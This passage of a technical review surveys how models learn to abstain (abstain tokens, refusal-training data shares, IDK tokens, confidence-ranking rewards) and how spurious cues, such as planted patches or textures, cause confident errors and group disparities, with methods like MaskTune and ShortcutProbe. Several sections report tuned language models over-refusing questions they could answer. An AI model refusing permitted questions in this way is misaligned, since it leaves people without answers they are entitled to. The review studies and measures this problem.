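Kanber doesn't explain how the nonsense questions were made. If they were corrupted in the same way as the training copies, the test mainly shows that the model recognizes that kind of corruption. The networks of Hendrycks and colleagues similarly learned to recognize only their artificial noise. A harder test would use sensible questions whose answers are missing from the passage.

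### A perfect score in a very small vocabulary

In Kanber's toy experiment, a small network receives one token out of 100 and has to name the token paired with it. The training data contain 20 common pairs, repeated 100 times each, and 20 rare pairs that occur once. Another 20 pairs never occur. Without the abstain token, the network gave confident wrong answers to 95% of the unseen inputs. With it, the network declined all of them at all six shares of corrupted samples, from 5% to 30%, and still answered every common input correctly. It declined between 40% and 50% of the rare inputs. Kanber says that higher shares raised this figure, but the difference between 40% and 50% is only two of the 20 rare pairs.

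A single token has no word order to shuffle or context to make incoherent. Kanber instead corrupted it with a "random token offset", which most naturally means adding a random number to the token's position in the vocabulary. The result is another token, and it could be one of the 20 "unseen" ones. The training data would then include that token with the label ABSTAIN. At $p = 0.2$, the 2,020 training examples yield about 404 corrupted copies. If the offsets landed evenly across the vocabulary, each unseen token would appear about four times, with only a 2% chance of not appearing at all. The network could then have scored 100% by memorizing labels.

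The preprint doesn't state the range of the offsets, so this remains an inference, and its simplest form, in which the offsets are evenly spread, conflicts with one result. Evenly spread offsets would land on the rare tokens just as often. A rare token would then have one genuine label against about four ABSTAIN labels at $p = 0.2$ and six at $p = 0.3$, so the network should have declined nearly all of the rare tokens, but it declined about half. Perhaps the offsets had a narrower range and reached only some of the rare tokens, in which case it is unclear whether they reached the unseen ones.

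The network could also have abstained on unseen tokens by default. With 404 copies, ABSTAIN is about four times as frequent as any other label, and a network that has learned nothing about a token may predict the most frequent label. Either explanation would account for the perfect score even if the network had not learned that it should abstain when input is incoherent.

### The share as a prior

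Why should the share matter at all? Take inputs of some particular kind, and let $f$ be how common they are among genuine inputs and $g$ how common they are among corrupted ones. The program adds $p$ corrupted copies per genuine example, so by the same counting as for unrelated pictures, cross-entropy is lowest when

$$P(\text{ABSTAIN}) = \frac{p\,g}{f + p\,g}$$

The table gives this probability for four kinds of input.

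| Corrupted relative to genuine, $g/f$ | $p = 0.05$ | $p = 0.10$ | $p = 0.20$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (looks genuine) | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 (obvious gibberish) | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.995 |

The share of corrupted samples acts as a prior, the probability of corruption that the model assigns before processing an input. It has little effect on inputs that are clearly clean or clearly corrupted, but a large effect where the two groups overlap. With the abstention penalty of Thulasidasan and colleagues, by contrast, the optimum doesn't depend on how often a marker appears.

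When a model outputs its most probable token, whether it abstains also depends on the probability of its best real answer. If that answer is right for a fraction $m$ of the genuine inputs of this kind, the model outputs ABSTAIN when $p\,g/f$ is greater than $m$. For an easy question with $m = 1$, $g/f$ has to exceed 10 at a share of 10% and 5 at a share of 20%. For a hard one with $m = 0.4$, the thresholds are only 4 and 2. Raising the share should therefore remove answers to hard, slightly odd questions first. Kanber's last row fits this, since the model declined another 5.3% of normal questions without losing correct answers, but with three runs and a spread of 2.4 points in accuracy, the result could be chance.

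As with unrelated pictures, a user can in the ideal case compensate for the share of corrupted samples by moving the threshold. Doubling $p$ doubles the odds of ABSTAIN for every input, so training at 10% and declining when the probability of ABSTAIN exceeds one third has the same effect as training at 20% and declining when it exceeds one half.

A real model also has to learn what corrupted inputs look like, and a low share gives it fewer examples to learn from. The 21-point spread between the three runs at $p = 0.05$ suggests that Kanber's model had too few, because a change in the prior alone should affect all three alike. Kanber's sweep can't separate the effect of the prior from that of the number of examples, since the number of corrupted copies rises with their share. Varying the number of genuine examples while keeping the number of corrupted copies fixed would separate them.

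### How much refusal to put in the training data

Researchers who work on larger language models usually call abstention "refusal", and they teach it by further training on questions answered with "I don't know". Models trained with *R-Tuning* (2023), an early method of this type, refused between 87% and 99% of the questions in three collections of questions that nobody should answer. But models trained this way also start to refuse questions they could have answered.

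A few studies have varied the amount of refusal data. *Listen, Think, and Understand* (2023) describes a model that answers questions about sound recordings. About 6.5% of the questions generated for its training were unanswerable. The model refused 69.3% of unanswerable test questions when trained with these examples and 51.9% when trained without them. Much of the tendency to refuse therefore came from the language model's earlier training, so the share of unanswerable questions in the new data did not alone determine how often the model refused.

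*FinRAG-12B* (Katerenchuk, Duboue and colleagues, 2026) reports a finer sweep for a commercial banking assistant that answers from retrieved documents. Its refusal examples pair a customer's question with passages that are on the right topic but lack the answer, so these examples overlap with answerable questions far more than gibberish does. The researchers tried shares from 10% to 30% in steps of two points and chose 22%. Beyond 26%, the model answered far fewer of the questions it should have answered. The paper gives no figures for the other shares. The 22% is the ratio of refusal examples to all other examples, as with Kanber's $p$, and equals 18% of the whole set.

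The order of training also had a large effect. The researchers chose to train first on public documents and financial reports, then on banking data, where 46% of the examples are refusals. The resulting model refused 13.2% of 258 test questions, and 56% of these refusals were correct. When the researchers mixed all the data from the start, the model refused 46.5% of the questions, and only 39% of the refusals were correct. A share of refusals that works in one training procedure may therefore fail badly in another.

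These figures also cast doubt on the claim that the refusal rate is well calibrated. If 39% of the mixed model's refusals were correct, at least 18% of the test questions were unanswerable. The chosen procedure correctly refused only about 7% of all questions, so it missed more than half of the unanswerable ones. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, refused 20.2% of the questions, which may be close to the right rate, although Katerenchuk and colleagues describe it as refusing too often.

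### Refusals that spill over

If the formula is right, models should refuse too often where refusal examples resemble questions they ought to answer. In *Refusal Tokens*, Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) tested this with about 2,000 example refusals, all of questions about events that happened after the model's training data ended or had an unclear date. They added between 1% and 100% of these examples to a training set that contained hardly any refusals. Adding just 200 made the model refuse other kinds of question more often. Adding all of them raised refusals of ordinary trivia questions from about 0% to about 15%.

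Adding one contrast example for each refusal, here a dated question about an event that the model did know, kept refusals of trivia questions at their original level. In terms of the formula, contrast examples raise $f$ exactly where $g$ is high, so the model has to learn what separates the two kinds of question. In a second experiment with a broader set of refusals, a model trained on about 10,000 refusals wrongly refused 31.8% of harmless questions that resembled the refused ones. Adding only about 1,000 contrast examples reduced this to 18.2%.

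*Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (2024) attributes over-refusal partly to the same overlap. The usual procedure gave "I don't know" labels to questions that the model had often answered wrongly. Some of these questions were nearly identical, in the model's internal representation, to others that kept their real answers, and the trained model then refused questions it could answer. The overlap is harder to remove here because the label depends on whether the model can answer the question, not on anything visible in the question itself.

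Jain and colleagues also put a special token before every response, one for refusals and another for answers. The user can then set a threshold on the probability of the refusal token instead of training several models with different shares. In the second experiment, the tokens alone lowered wrong refusals from 18.2% to 13.3%. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 raised them to 22.8%, but the model also refused more of the questions it should have refused. This fits the formula, which predicts that changing the threshold can substitute for changing the share. The tokens don't fully determine what follows, since 46 of the 323 responses that began with the answer token were still refusals.

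Does tuning a model to refuse make it better at choosing what to refuse, or does it only refuse more? *DeclineCraft* (2026), a benchmark for models that combine retrieved documents with their own knowledge, points to the second. Its researchers tested two models tuned with a method called Trust-Align:

| Model | Unanswerable questions refused, before and after | Correct answers to answerable questions, before and after | Answerable questions attempted, after |
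|---|---|---|---|
| Trust-Align 3B | 35.7%, then 89.3% | 49.1%, then 22.7% | 43.6% |
| Trust-Align 7B | 57.0%, then 89.7% | 57.9%, then 24.5% | 42.7% |

The untuned version of the smaller model could answer 43.2% of the answerable questions that the tuned version refused, compared with 49.1% of all answerable questions. For the larger model, the figures were 52.4% and 57.9%. Among answerable questions, the tuned models were therefore only slightly better than random at refusing the ones their untuned versions could not answer.

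*Abstain-R1* (2026) uses reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and a program rewards the good ones. It reports more encouraging results, with better abstention, better accuracy and only a small increase in false refusals. In *DeclineCraft*'s tests, this model refused 87.7% of unanswerable questions and attempted 73.1% of answerable ones. That is a far better balance than Trust-Align's, but Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose Google model, refused the same share of unanswerable questions and attempted 78.7% of answerable ones.

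A model trained to refuse can also learn to rely on an irrelevant sign. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), half of the training prompts contained an instruction to say "I don't know" when a question had no answer. When the researchers removed the instruction from the test prompts, the model's accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero. The model had learned to refuse only when the instruction was present, so the instruction was a marker, much like the smudge on the photographs.

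### Moving probability when the model errs

Cohen and colleagues avoid the choice of a share altogether, because their method has no examples labelled "abstain". They continue training a finished language model on ordinary text and add an "I don't know" token, IDK, to its vocabulary. Whenever the model's top prediction for the next token is wrong, they move part of the target from the correct token to IDK. The part moved is

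$$\lambda = \Pi\left(1 - \frac{P(\text{correct token})}{\max_i P(i)}\right)$$

with $\Pi = \tfrac12$. The training target is then $1-\lambda$ on the correct token and $\lambda$ on IDK. If the model gives 0.8 to a wrong token and 0.1 to the correct one, $\lambda$ is 0.44. If the top prediction is correct, $\lambda$ is zero, and an extra term, $-\log(1 - P(\text{IDK}))$, penalizes any probability on IDK.

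$\lambda$ responds mainly to confident errors, although Cohen and colleagues call it an uncertainty factor. A model that gives 0.11 to a wrong token and 0.10 to the correct one is very unsure, yet $\lambda$ is below 0.05. The focus on confident errors may be an advantage, because those are the errors that a threshold misses.

The limit of one half ensures that the correct token gets at least as much of the target as IDK in any single case. IDK can still become the most probable token overall, because it receives part of the target each time the model errs, while the rest goes to whichever token was correct in that text. Without the limit and the penalty, training collapsed and the model put most of its probability on IDK everywhere. The formula suggests that this happened because the maximum runs over all tokens, so once IDK has the highest probability, the prediction counts as wrong and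 IDK receives more of the target. Raising $\Pi$ made the model catch more of its errors but also decline slightly more questions it could answer, so $\Pi$ has some of the same effect as the share of corrupted samples in Kanber's method.

The main experiment used Mistral-7B, a model from 2023, on five sets of factual questions. The table compares the IDK token with a threshold on the probability of the answer's first token. The researchers tuned this threshold on separate questions. The coverage figures follow from their precision and recall.

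| Questions | Accuracy without abstention | Threshold: coverage | Threshold: accuracy when answering | IDK: coverage | IDK: accuracy when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA Google-RE | 48.1% | 67% | 60.0% | 57% | 71.1% |
| LAMA T-REx | 71.2% | 79% | 80.4% | 74% | 88.5% |
| LAMA SQuAD | 45.8% | 52% | 64.4% | 62% | 72.0% |
| TriviaQA | 52.0% | 58% | 70.4% | 72% | 72.5% |
| PopQA | 35.5% | 32% | 64.6% | 26% | 78.1% |

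On LAMA SQuAD and TriviaQA, the model with the token answered more questions and was right more often. On the other three it answered fewer but gave about as many correct answers, so most of the answers it dropped were wrong. On TriviaQA it declined 28% of the questions and still gave as many correct answers as the original model. Further training on the same text with the ordinary loss changed little, so the gain didn't come from newly learned facts.

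Semantic entropy is a stronger baseline. As Cohen and colleagues applied it, the method samples several answers from the unchanged model and abstains unless more than half agree in meaning. Its accuracy when answering was within about four points of the IDK token's on every set except PopQA, where it was 68.7%. The original model therefore already contained much of the information needed to abstain, though semantic entropy has to generate several answers to use it. The comparison has only one threshold per set and no full risk-coverage curves.

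The method worked poorly in the two smallest models tested, which had 70 and 160 million adjustable weights. The probability of the new token was at first so small that the computer rounded it to zero. This made the loss enormous, and training damaged the models' general ability to predict text. The method harmed larger models only slightly, lowering their scores for summarizing documents by less than half a point. The researchers did not test nonsense questions, the task where Kanber's token did best, so nobody has yet compared the two tokens on it.

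### Rewarding the order of the answers

Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, train the ranking itself and leave the decision to abstain for later. Their model answers a question and then states its confidence as a number. During reinforcement learning, a program pools 1,536 answers (32 to each of 48 questions) and sorts them by stated confidence. With $N$ answers in the pool and $r$ the rank counted from the least confident, the reward is plus or minus

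$$w_r = \sum_{j=1}^{r} \frac{1}{N-j+1}$$

with a plus for a correct answer and a minus for a wrong one. These are, up to a constant factor, the weights that AURC gives to errors. AURC itself has no term for correct answers, so Luo and colleagues added the positive half, which also pushes the confidence of right and wrong answers further apart.

They compared this reward with one for correct answers alone and another that also rewards confidence scores for matching the true chance of being right. The table shows AURC for Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, after training on questions that combine several facts (HotPotQA) or on mathematics (BigMath).

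| Reward | HotPotQA training, similar questions | HotPotQA training, other questions | BigMath training, similar questions | BigMath training, other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no further training | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| correct answers | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.53 |
| correct answers and matching confidence | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| ranking | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.45 |

The ranking reward was best in all four columns. On questions similar to HotPotQA, its most confident tenth of answers had an accuracy of 66.0%, compared with 53.5% for the reward with matching confidence. Rewarding only correct answers made abstention on other kinds of question worse than before training. That model expressed almost complete confidence whether it was right or wrong, so a confidence threshold could barely separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

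However, the scores that the ranking reward produces are not probabilities. On the HotPotQA questions, they differed from the true accuracy by 0.24 on average, compared with 0.05 for the reward with matching confidence. A user therefore can't apply Chow's rule directly to these scores and has to find a threshold on held-out examples.

Luo and colleagues also ran a stricter test on medical examination questions. The models got 57% to 59% right when they answered every question. The researchers chose thresholds on 1,272 questions to reach 75% accuracy and applied them to another 1,273. The model with the ranking reward answered 3.0% of the new questions and got 78.9% of those right. The model with matching confidence answered 1.4% and got 72.2% right. The model rewarded only for correct answers couldn't reach the target at any threshold.

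This is 30 questions right out of 38, against 13 out of 18. A model with a true accuracy of exactly 75% would get at least 30 right out of 38 more than a third of the time, so the test doesn't establish that the ranking model meets the target. The full risk-coverage curves are better evidence for the method. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that optimizing the whole curve doesn't guarantee good coverage at any particular level of risk, and they suggest training for a single target risk when the user knows it in advance.

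## When a misleading cue makes the network confident, and how such cues are found

The methods described so far all depend on some sign in the network's output that an answer may be wrong. A spurious cue, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the task, can remove that sign. Thulasidasan's smudged pictures had random labels, so abstaining was the network's best option. If every smudged picture instead showed a dog and was labeled correctly, the network could lower its loss by answering "dog" with near certainty whenever the smudge was present, without using any feature of the animal. If someone later smudged a picture of a ship, the network would probably call it a dog with high confidence, and a confidence threshold would let the error through.

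An abstention class doesn't prevent this. In the smudge experiments, the best abstention probability was $1-\alpha/H$, which falls to zero as the cross-entropy $H$ drops to the penalty $\alpha$. Take ten classes and a cue that matches the label with probability $m$, with the mismatches spread evenly over the other nine classes. A network that used only the cue would have

$$H = -m\log m-(1-m)\log\frac{1-m}{9}$$

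| Cue matches the label | $H$ | Best abstention probability at $\alpha=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (no information) | 2.30 | 0.78 |
| 50% | 1.79 | 0.72 |
| 75% | 1.11 | 0.55 |
| 91% | 0.50 | 0 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

Once the cue matches the label about 91% of the time, the network gains nothing by abstaining. A network that also uses the object in the picture has a lower $H$ and abstains even less.

Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Stable but Wrong*, compared a cue on correctly labelled pictures with plain label noise. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 30 epochs, then continued for another 30 after either adding a faint 4 by 4 pixel patch to every training picture of an automobile or randomly changing the labels of about half the automobiles. The network was then right on 57.8% of ordinary automobile test pictures in the patch condition and 93.6% in the label condition. The patch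 results had a standard deviation of 17 points over five runs, but the difference is large. The training loss kept falling throughout. Unlike in the smudge test, no marker showed which labels were wrong, but the results show that a cue on correctly labelled pictures can reduce accuracy more than many wrong labels do.

Real pictures can contain such cues without anyone planting them. Zhang and colleagues selected chest X-rays so that every enlarged heart in the training data had been photographed from the front and every normal chest from the back. The network correctly classified 97.9% of the validation pictures, which had the same pairing, but only 39.6% of test pictures with the pairing reversed. Someone setting a confidence threshold on that validation set would have found almost no errors. Geifman and El-Yaniv's selection with guaranteed risk would have failed for the same reason.

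### How common does the cue have to be?

In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) trained small networks on the dogs, ships and automobiles from CIFAR-10. As a cue, they put a coloured square in the lower right corner of some of the dog pictures in the training set. They tried 17 shares between 0% and 100% of the dogs and trained a network from scratch for each. They then tested the networks on ships with the square, a combination that never occurred in training, and on dogs without it.

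As the share of training dogs with the square rose, accuracy fell much sooner on patched ships than on unpatched dogs. The networks quickly began to classify the ships as dogs, but they continued to recognize the dogs until almost all the training dogs had the square.

The difference follows from the proportions in the training pictures. Every training picture with the square is a dog, whether 5% or 95% of the dogs have it, so the square is a perfect sign of a dog once the network has had enough examples to learn it. Its absence is much weaker evidence. If a share $s$ of the dogs has the square, its absence multiplies the odds of "dog" against "ship" by $1-s$, which is 0.5 at a share of 50%, 0.05 at 95%, and zero only at 100%. A cue on a small minority of pictures can therefore cause confident errors while accuracy on ordinary pictures remains good.

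Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, blended a texture into every CIFAR-10 picture, with one texture for each class. They trained with the texture matching the label at several different rates, then measured accuracy on test pictures with either matching textures or conflicting ones, such as a ship with the texture for dogs. In one set of tests, they trained only a final classifier on seven fixed representations of the pictures, most of them from networks that others had already trained. In the other, they trained two whole networks.

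| Texture matches the label in training | Fixed: right, matching texture | Fixed: right, conflicting texture | Fixed: names the texture's class | Whole network: right, conflicting texture | Whole network: names the texture's class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57.9% | 56.9% | 4.9% | 30.5% | 6.8% |
| 25% | 72.0% | 55.2% | 9.9% | 24.3% | 29.0% |
| 50% | 84.0% | 50.8% | 18.3% | 15.4% | 55.8% |
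| 75% | 91.3% | 44.9% | 29.3% | 8.8% | 74.7% |
| 100% | 100% | 11.4% | 85.5% | 0% | 100% |

The third, fourth and last two columns of figures are all for the same conflicting pictures. Accuracy on matching pictures rises from 57.9% to 100% as the cue becomes more reliable, so someone who monitors only this accuracy would see steady improvement. The whole networks came to depend on the texture much sooner than the classifiers on fixed representations did. A plausible reason is that most of the fixed representations already contained good features of the objects, whereas a new network has to learn these and can learn a texture faster.

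Park and colleagues' results from a similar test with handwritten digits imply that classifiers can be highly confident when they are wrong. The reported score is the sum of the error rate on conflicting pictures, the rate of naming the texture's class, and the average gap between confidence and accuracy. When the texture always matched the class in training, the score was 2.930, and subtracting the first two parts leaves a gap of 0.96. Accuracy on the conflicting digits was only 0.5%, so the average confidence must have been about 96%. At least 65% of the answers therefore had a confidence above 0.9, and nearly all of those were wrong. When the texture carried no information, the gap was about 0.21. These results are for classifiers on fixed representations, but they confirm that a reliable cue can put errors at the very top of a confidence ranking, where they raise AURC the most.

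### Who gets the wrong answers

A cue usually fails for a particular group of inputs. Waterbirds, a standard test collection, consists of birds pasted onto photographs of land or water. Most landbirds in its training set appear over land and most waterbirds over water, so a network can use the background as a cue. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the task is to recognize blond hair, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training pictures show blond men. An ordinary network classified 95.6% of CelebA pictures correctly but only 47.2% of those showing blond men, according to figures quoted in *MaskTune* (Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues, 2022).

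Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, found that declining the least confident inputs often puts such a group at a greater disadvantage. Across five collections of pictures and texts, abstention could raise average accuracy while widening the gaps between groups, and for some groups accuracy fell as the classifier declined more inputs.

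A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose there are two classes, and give each input a margin that is positive if the answer is right and negative if it is wrong. The size of the margin is the confidence. If the margins in a group follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation 1, and the classifier answers only when the size of the margin exceeds $\tau$, the group's selective accuracy is

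$$\frac{\Phi(\mu-\tau)}{\Phi(\mu-\tau)+\Phi(-\mu-\tau)}$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$.

| Group's accuracy without abstention | Accuracy at $\tau=1$ | Coverage at $\tau=1$ | Accuracy at $\tau=2$ | Coverage at $\tau=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 99.5% | 74% | almost 100% | 36% |
| 60% | 68.4% | 33% | 76.9% | 5% |
| 40% | 31.6% | 33% | 23.1% | 5% |

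For the group that starts at 40% accuracy, most of the confident answers are wrong, so a stricter threshold removes right answers faster than wrong ones. The accuracy gap between this group and the best one grows from 55 points to 68 and then 77. The group that starts at 60% gains accuracy, but at $\tau=1$ the classifier abstains on two thirds of its members and only a quarter of the best group. If the weaker groups are small, the overall risk-coverage curve will barely show these differences.

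In this model, a threshold helps a group only if the group's accuracy starts above one half. Blond men in CelebA, at 47.2%, are just below that. *ShortcutProbe* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025) reports a worse case from CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays grouped by race and sex, where an ordinary network was right on 90.8% of all images but only 22.0% of those in the worst group. Real margins need not be symmetrical, so the model is only a rough guide. Jones and colleagues found that abstention improved every group when the networks had first been trained to have similar accuracy across groups. This suggests reducing a network's dependence on a cue before setting a threshold, which requires finding the cue or at least the inputs on which it fails.

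### Hiding what the network used

MaskTune reduces dependence on a cue without anyone having to name it. Its steps are:

1. Train an ordinary network to the end.
2. For each training picture, compute a heat map of the regions that contributed most to the predicted class.
3. Black out the pixels whose value on the map is more than two standard deviations above that picture's average.
4. Train the finished network for one more epoch on the masked pictures, with their original labels and small training steps.

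The network has to find other features that predict the label when its preferred ones are hidden. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues train for only one epoch because longer training or larger steps made the network forget what it had learned before.

The first test of MaskTune used handwritten digits, and the task was to separate 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. A small blue square appeared on 99% of the training pictures in the low group and 1% of those in the high group. In the test, the square appeared only on the high digits. MaskTune classified 98.3% of the test pictures correctly, whereas the same procedure with randomly placed masks reached 59.1%. Training on pictures with missing parts is therefore not enough by itself, because the position of the mask matters.

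Two cues were harder to mask than one. When the researchers planted two coloured patches, one round of masking reached only 24.7% accuracy on the misleading test pictures, evidently because it hid one patch and left the other available. A second round, which kept the old masks and added new ones, raised accuracy to 97.0%. A user who doesn't know how many cues there are can't tell in advance how many rounds to run. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues suggest stopping when the network can no longer fit the masked training data.

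On CelebA, one round raised accuracy in the worst group from 47.2% to 78.0% but lowered average accuracy from 95.6% to 91.3%. On Waterbirds, it raised worst-group accuracy from 80.8% to 86.4%, compared with 89.3% for a method given each picture's group. The researchers had first removed Waterbirds pictures with contradictory content and corrected labels that gave the wrong type of bird. In earlier work on the uncorrected collection, the ordinary network had reached only 60% in the worst group, so some failures blamed on the background probably came from bad data.

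Masking works only if the cue occupies a limited region. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues acknowledge that masking may fail if a camera or scanner slightly shifts all the pixel values in some pictures. Removing that kind of cue would require blacking out the whole picture, and the same would apply to blur.

### Learning from confident mistakes

ShortcutProbe looks for cues in the network's internal representation of a picture, the list of numbers that enters the last layer. For each class, it compares two sets of pictures that the network did not train on. For "waterbird", one set contains waterbirds that the network classified correctly, and the other contains landbirds that it misclassified as waterbirds. A cue that led the network to give the same answer for both sets cannot be what defines a waterbird.

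The method then fits a small set of directions in the space of representations. It chooses them so that the part of a representation along these directions is enough to produce the shared answer, while still staying close to the full representation. Zheng and colleagues treat this part as the shortcut. In the last step, they retrain only the final layer by minimizing

$$\lambda\,\frac{L_{\text{pictures}}}{L_{\text{shortcut}}}$$

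The ratio divides the loss on whole pictures by the loss when the classifier receives only the shortcut. Lowering it makes the classifier accurate on whole pictures and inaccurate when only the shortcut is available.

| Collection | Ordinary: worst group | Ordinary: average | ShortcutProbe: worst group | ShortcutProbe: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 80.3% | 93.3% | 90.8% | 95.0% |
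| CelebA | 45.6% | 95.2% | 83.4% | 91.4% |
| CheXpert | 22.0% | 90.8% | 75.0% | 79.0% |

Accuracy rose a great deal for the worst groups, though average accuracy on CheXpert fell by almost 12 points. In a control experiment, Zheng and colleagues replaced the learned directions with random ones and still improved on retraining without the denominator, so some of the gain may come from the form of the loss rather than from finding the right shortcuts.

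The method worked best with pictures on which the network was very confident. This makes sense because a confident mistake is more likely than a hesitant one to come from a feature the network relies on heavily. The errors that a threshold cannot catch are therefore the most useful for this kind of detection, but the method needs a set of pictures that contains them. Training pictures brought little improvement on Waterbirds, since the network already classified most of them correctly. A held-out set with the same perfect pairing as the training data, as in the chest X-ray example, would also contain few informative mistakes.

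### Which answers change under blur?

The method in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) does not require examples of the network's mistakes on held-out data. It blurs every training picture in the same way and flags those whose class, as predicted by a fully trained network, changes. It then trains a new network on the same data, drawing flagged and unflagged pictures equally often within each class.

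| Waterbirds training pictures | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 7.3% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 70.7% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 69.6% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 3.5% |

The test found about 70% of the birds on unusual backgrounds. Only 169 of the 462 flagged pictures were such birds, but giving an ordinary picture extra weight does little harm. Worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when Kumar used the true groups.

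Kumar proposes that a network classifies typical pictures by a shared rule and memorizes the exceptions one by one, and that memorized answers are more fragile. A simpler possibility is that blur removes the fine detail of a bird but leaves the colour and coarse structure of the background, so a landbird over water loses the evidence for "landbird" and keeps the evidence for "waterbird". Its prediction would then change even if the network had memorized nothing. The distinction matters for other data, because if the cue were a fine texture, blur would remove it and might flag the typical pictures instead. Kumar tested one collection with one random seed and one strength of blur, which isn't enough to decide between the two explanations.

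Results for these methods are also hard to compare across papers. The ordinary network's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 57.3% in Kumar's study, 80.3% in the study by Zheng and colleagues, and 80.8% on the corrected data in the study by Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues. That range is as large as the improvement Kumar reports, so only the differences within each study are informative.

### What explanation maps miss

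A heat map of a wrong answer can fail to reveal a misleading cue when the error comes from the cue's absence. In the smudge experiments, maps clearly highlighted the smudge, but it was present in the picture and Thulasidasan already knew about it. Bacha and George trained a network to separate sheep from cows, with a red square on the training sheep only. The network then misclassified many sheep without the square as cows. A standard heat map (Grad-CAM) for one of these errors highlighted the sheep, which might suggest that the animal's appearance caused the error. The actual cause was the missing square, which no map of the test picture can highlight.

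Their alternative traces the error back to the training data. For a given test picture, it computes the direction in which a training step on that picture would change the network's weights, and does the same for every training picture. It treats two pictures as related if these directions are similar, and a training picture as harmful if its direction opposes the test picture's. The method then measures how much each pixel of the training picture affects this similarity. For the misclassified sheep, it found training pictures of sheep with the square, and the pixels that affected the similarity most were on the square.

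Bacha and George repeated this in the experiment with dogs and ships. For each share of dogs with the square, they took five patched ships, found the ten most harmful training pictures and measured what proportion of the top 10% of pixels fell inside the square. This proportion rose as the square became more common among the dogs, which agrees with the fall in accuracy, although five test pictures per share is a small sample. The researchers also knew where to measure. A user without that knowledge would see a bright corner on some training pictures and still have to decide whether it mattered.

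Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanation methods can reveal a misleading cue that the user doesn't already know about in *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained networks that demonstrably relied on planted cues, then examined heat maps, explanations based on human concepts, and rankings of influential training examples. None of these methods was effective when the user didn't know which cue to look for, and a blurred background was especially hard to find. Heat maps could also suggest that a network depended on a cue when it didn't. The finding also applies to Bacha and George's approach, which combines a ranking of training examples with a heat map, although Adebayo and colleagues did not test that combination.

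The word-level explanations of abstention in pathology reports are open to the same doubt, because a list of influential words helps only if a reader can tell which of them should not matter. MaskTune needs no human reader, but it still depends on its heat maps covering the cue. Explanation maps seem more useful for confirming a suspected cue than for finding a new one. A researcher can confirm the cue by adding or removing it and seeing whether the answer changes, as Thulasidasan did with the smudge.

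### Declining when two rules disagree

If two networks rely on different features, their disagreement can be a reason to abstain. Suppose that all the cows in the training data stand on grass. One network may have learned to recognize the grass, and another, trained with the grass masked, to recognize the cow itself. Both predict "cow" for a cow on grass. For a dog on grass, the first still predicts "cow" but the second probably doesn't, so the pair can abstain even if each network is very confident.

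Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues prove a version of this for linear models with more adjustable weights than training examples. Let $s$ be the masked feature, let $z$ be the list of all the others, and let $\beta$ be the smallest set of weights that predicts $s$ from $z$ in the training data. If the original model used $s$, the two models agree on a new input exactly when

$$s=\beta^\top z$$

They agree only if the masked feature still has the same relation to the other features as in training. The proof covers linear models that predict a number, so for image networks it is only a motivation.

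In practice, MaskTune uses a softer rule. It multiplies the probabilities that the original and retrained networks give to a class, and answers only if the product exceeds a threshold. The researchers used validation pictures to choose a threshold that would reach a target coverage. The table gives error rates for three of the methods they compared, including one-sided prediction, another selective classification method.

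| Pictures | Target coverage | Softmax response | One-sided prediction | MaskTune |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95% | 8.74% | 6.98% | 6.54% |
| CIFAR-10 | 90% | 6.52% | 4.67% | 4.74% |
| House numbers | 95% | 1.86% | 1.83% | 1.84% |
| House numbers | 90% | 1.04% | 1.01% | 0.96% |
| Cats and dogs | 95% | 3.46% | 2.97% | 2.96% |
| Cats and dogs | 90% | 2.28% | 1.74% | 1.94% |

MaskTune had a lower error rate than the softmax response in every row and about the same error rate as one-sided prediction. It also did better than SelectiveNet and Deep Gamblers, two networks trained to abstain. But MaskTune combines two networks, and averaging or multiplying the outputs of several networks often helps even without masks. A comparison with two ordinary networks combined the same way would show how much the masks contribute.

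More importantly, none of these three collections contained a planted cue. The results show that MaskTune can rank ordinary errors well, but not that disagreement catches the confident errors a cue causes. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues had suitable data in Waterbirds and CelebA, but reported only accuracy without abstention on them. Disagreement is attractive because it might catch these confident errors, but the case that it does still rests mainly on argument.

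*ACE* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) creates the disagreement on purpose. It addresses the hardest case, in which the cue and the intended feature indicate the same answer in every labelled example, so the labels alone cannot show which one is right. It uses one network with two output layers, called heads, which both learn to give the correct answer on the labelled data. Training also uses unlabelled pictures from the new setting, where the cue and the intended feature sometimes indicate different answers. The method finds the pictures on which the heads already differ most and trains the heads to differ more confidently on those pictures. The heads may agree on the rest.

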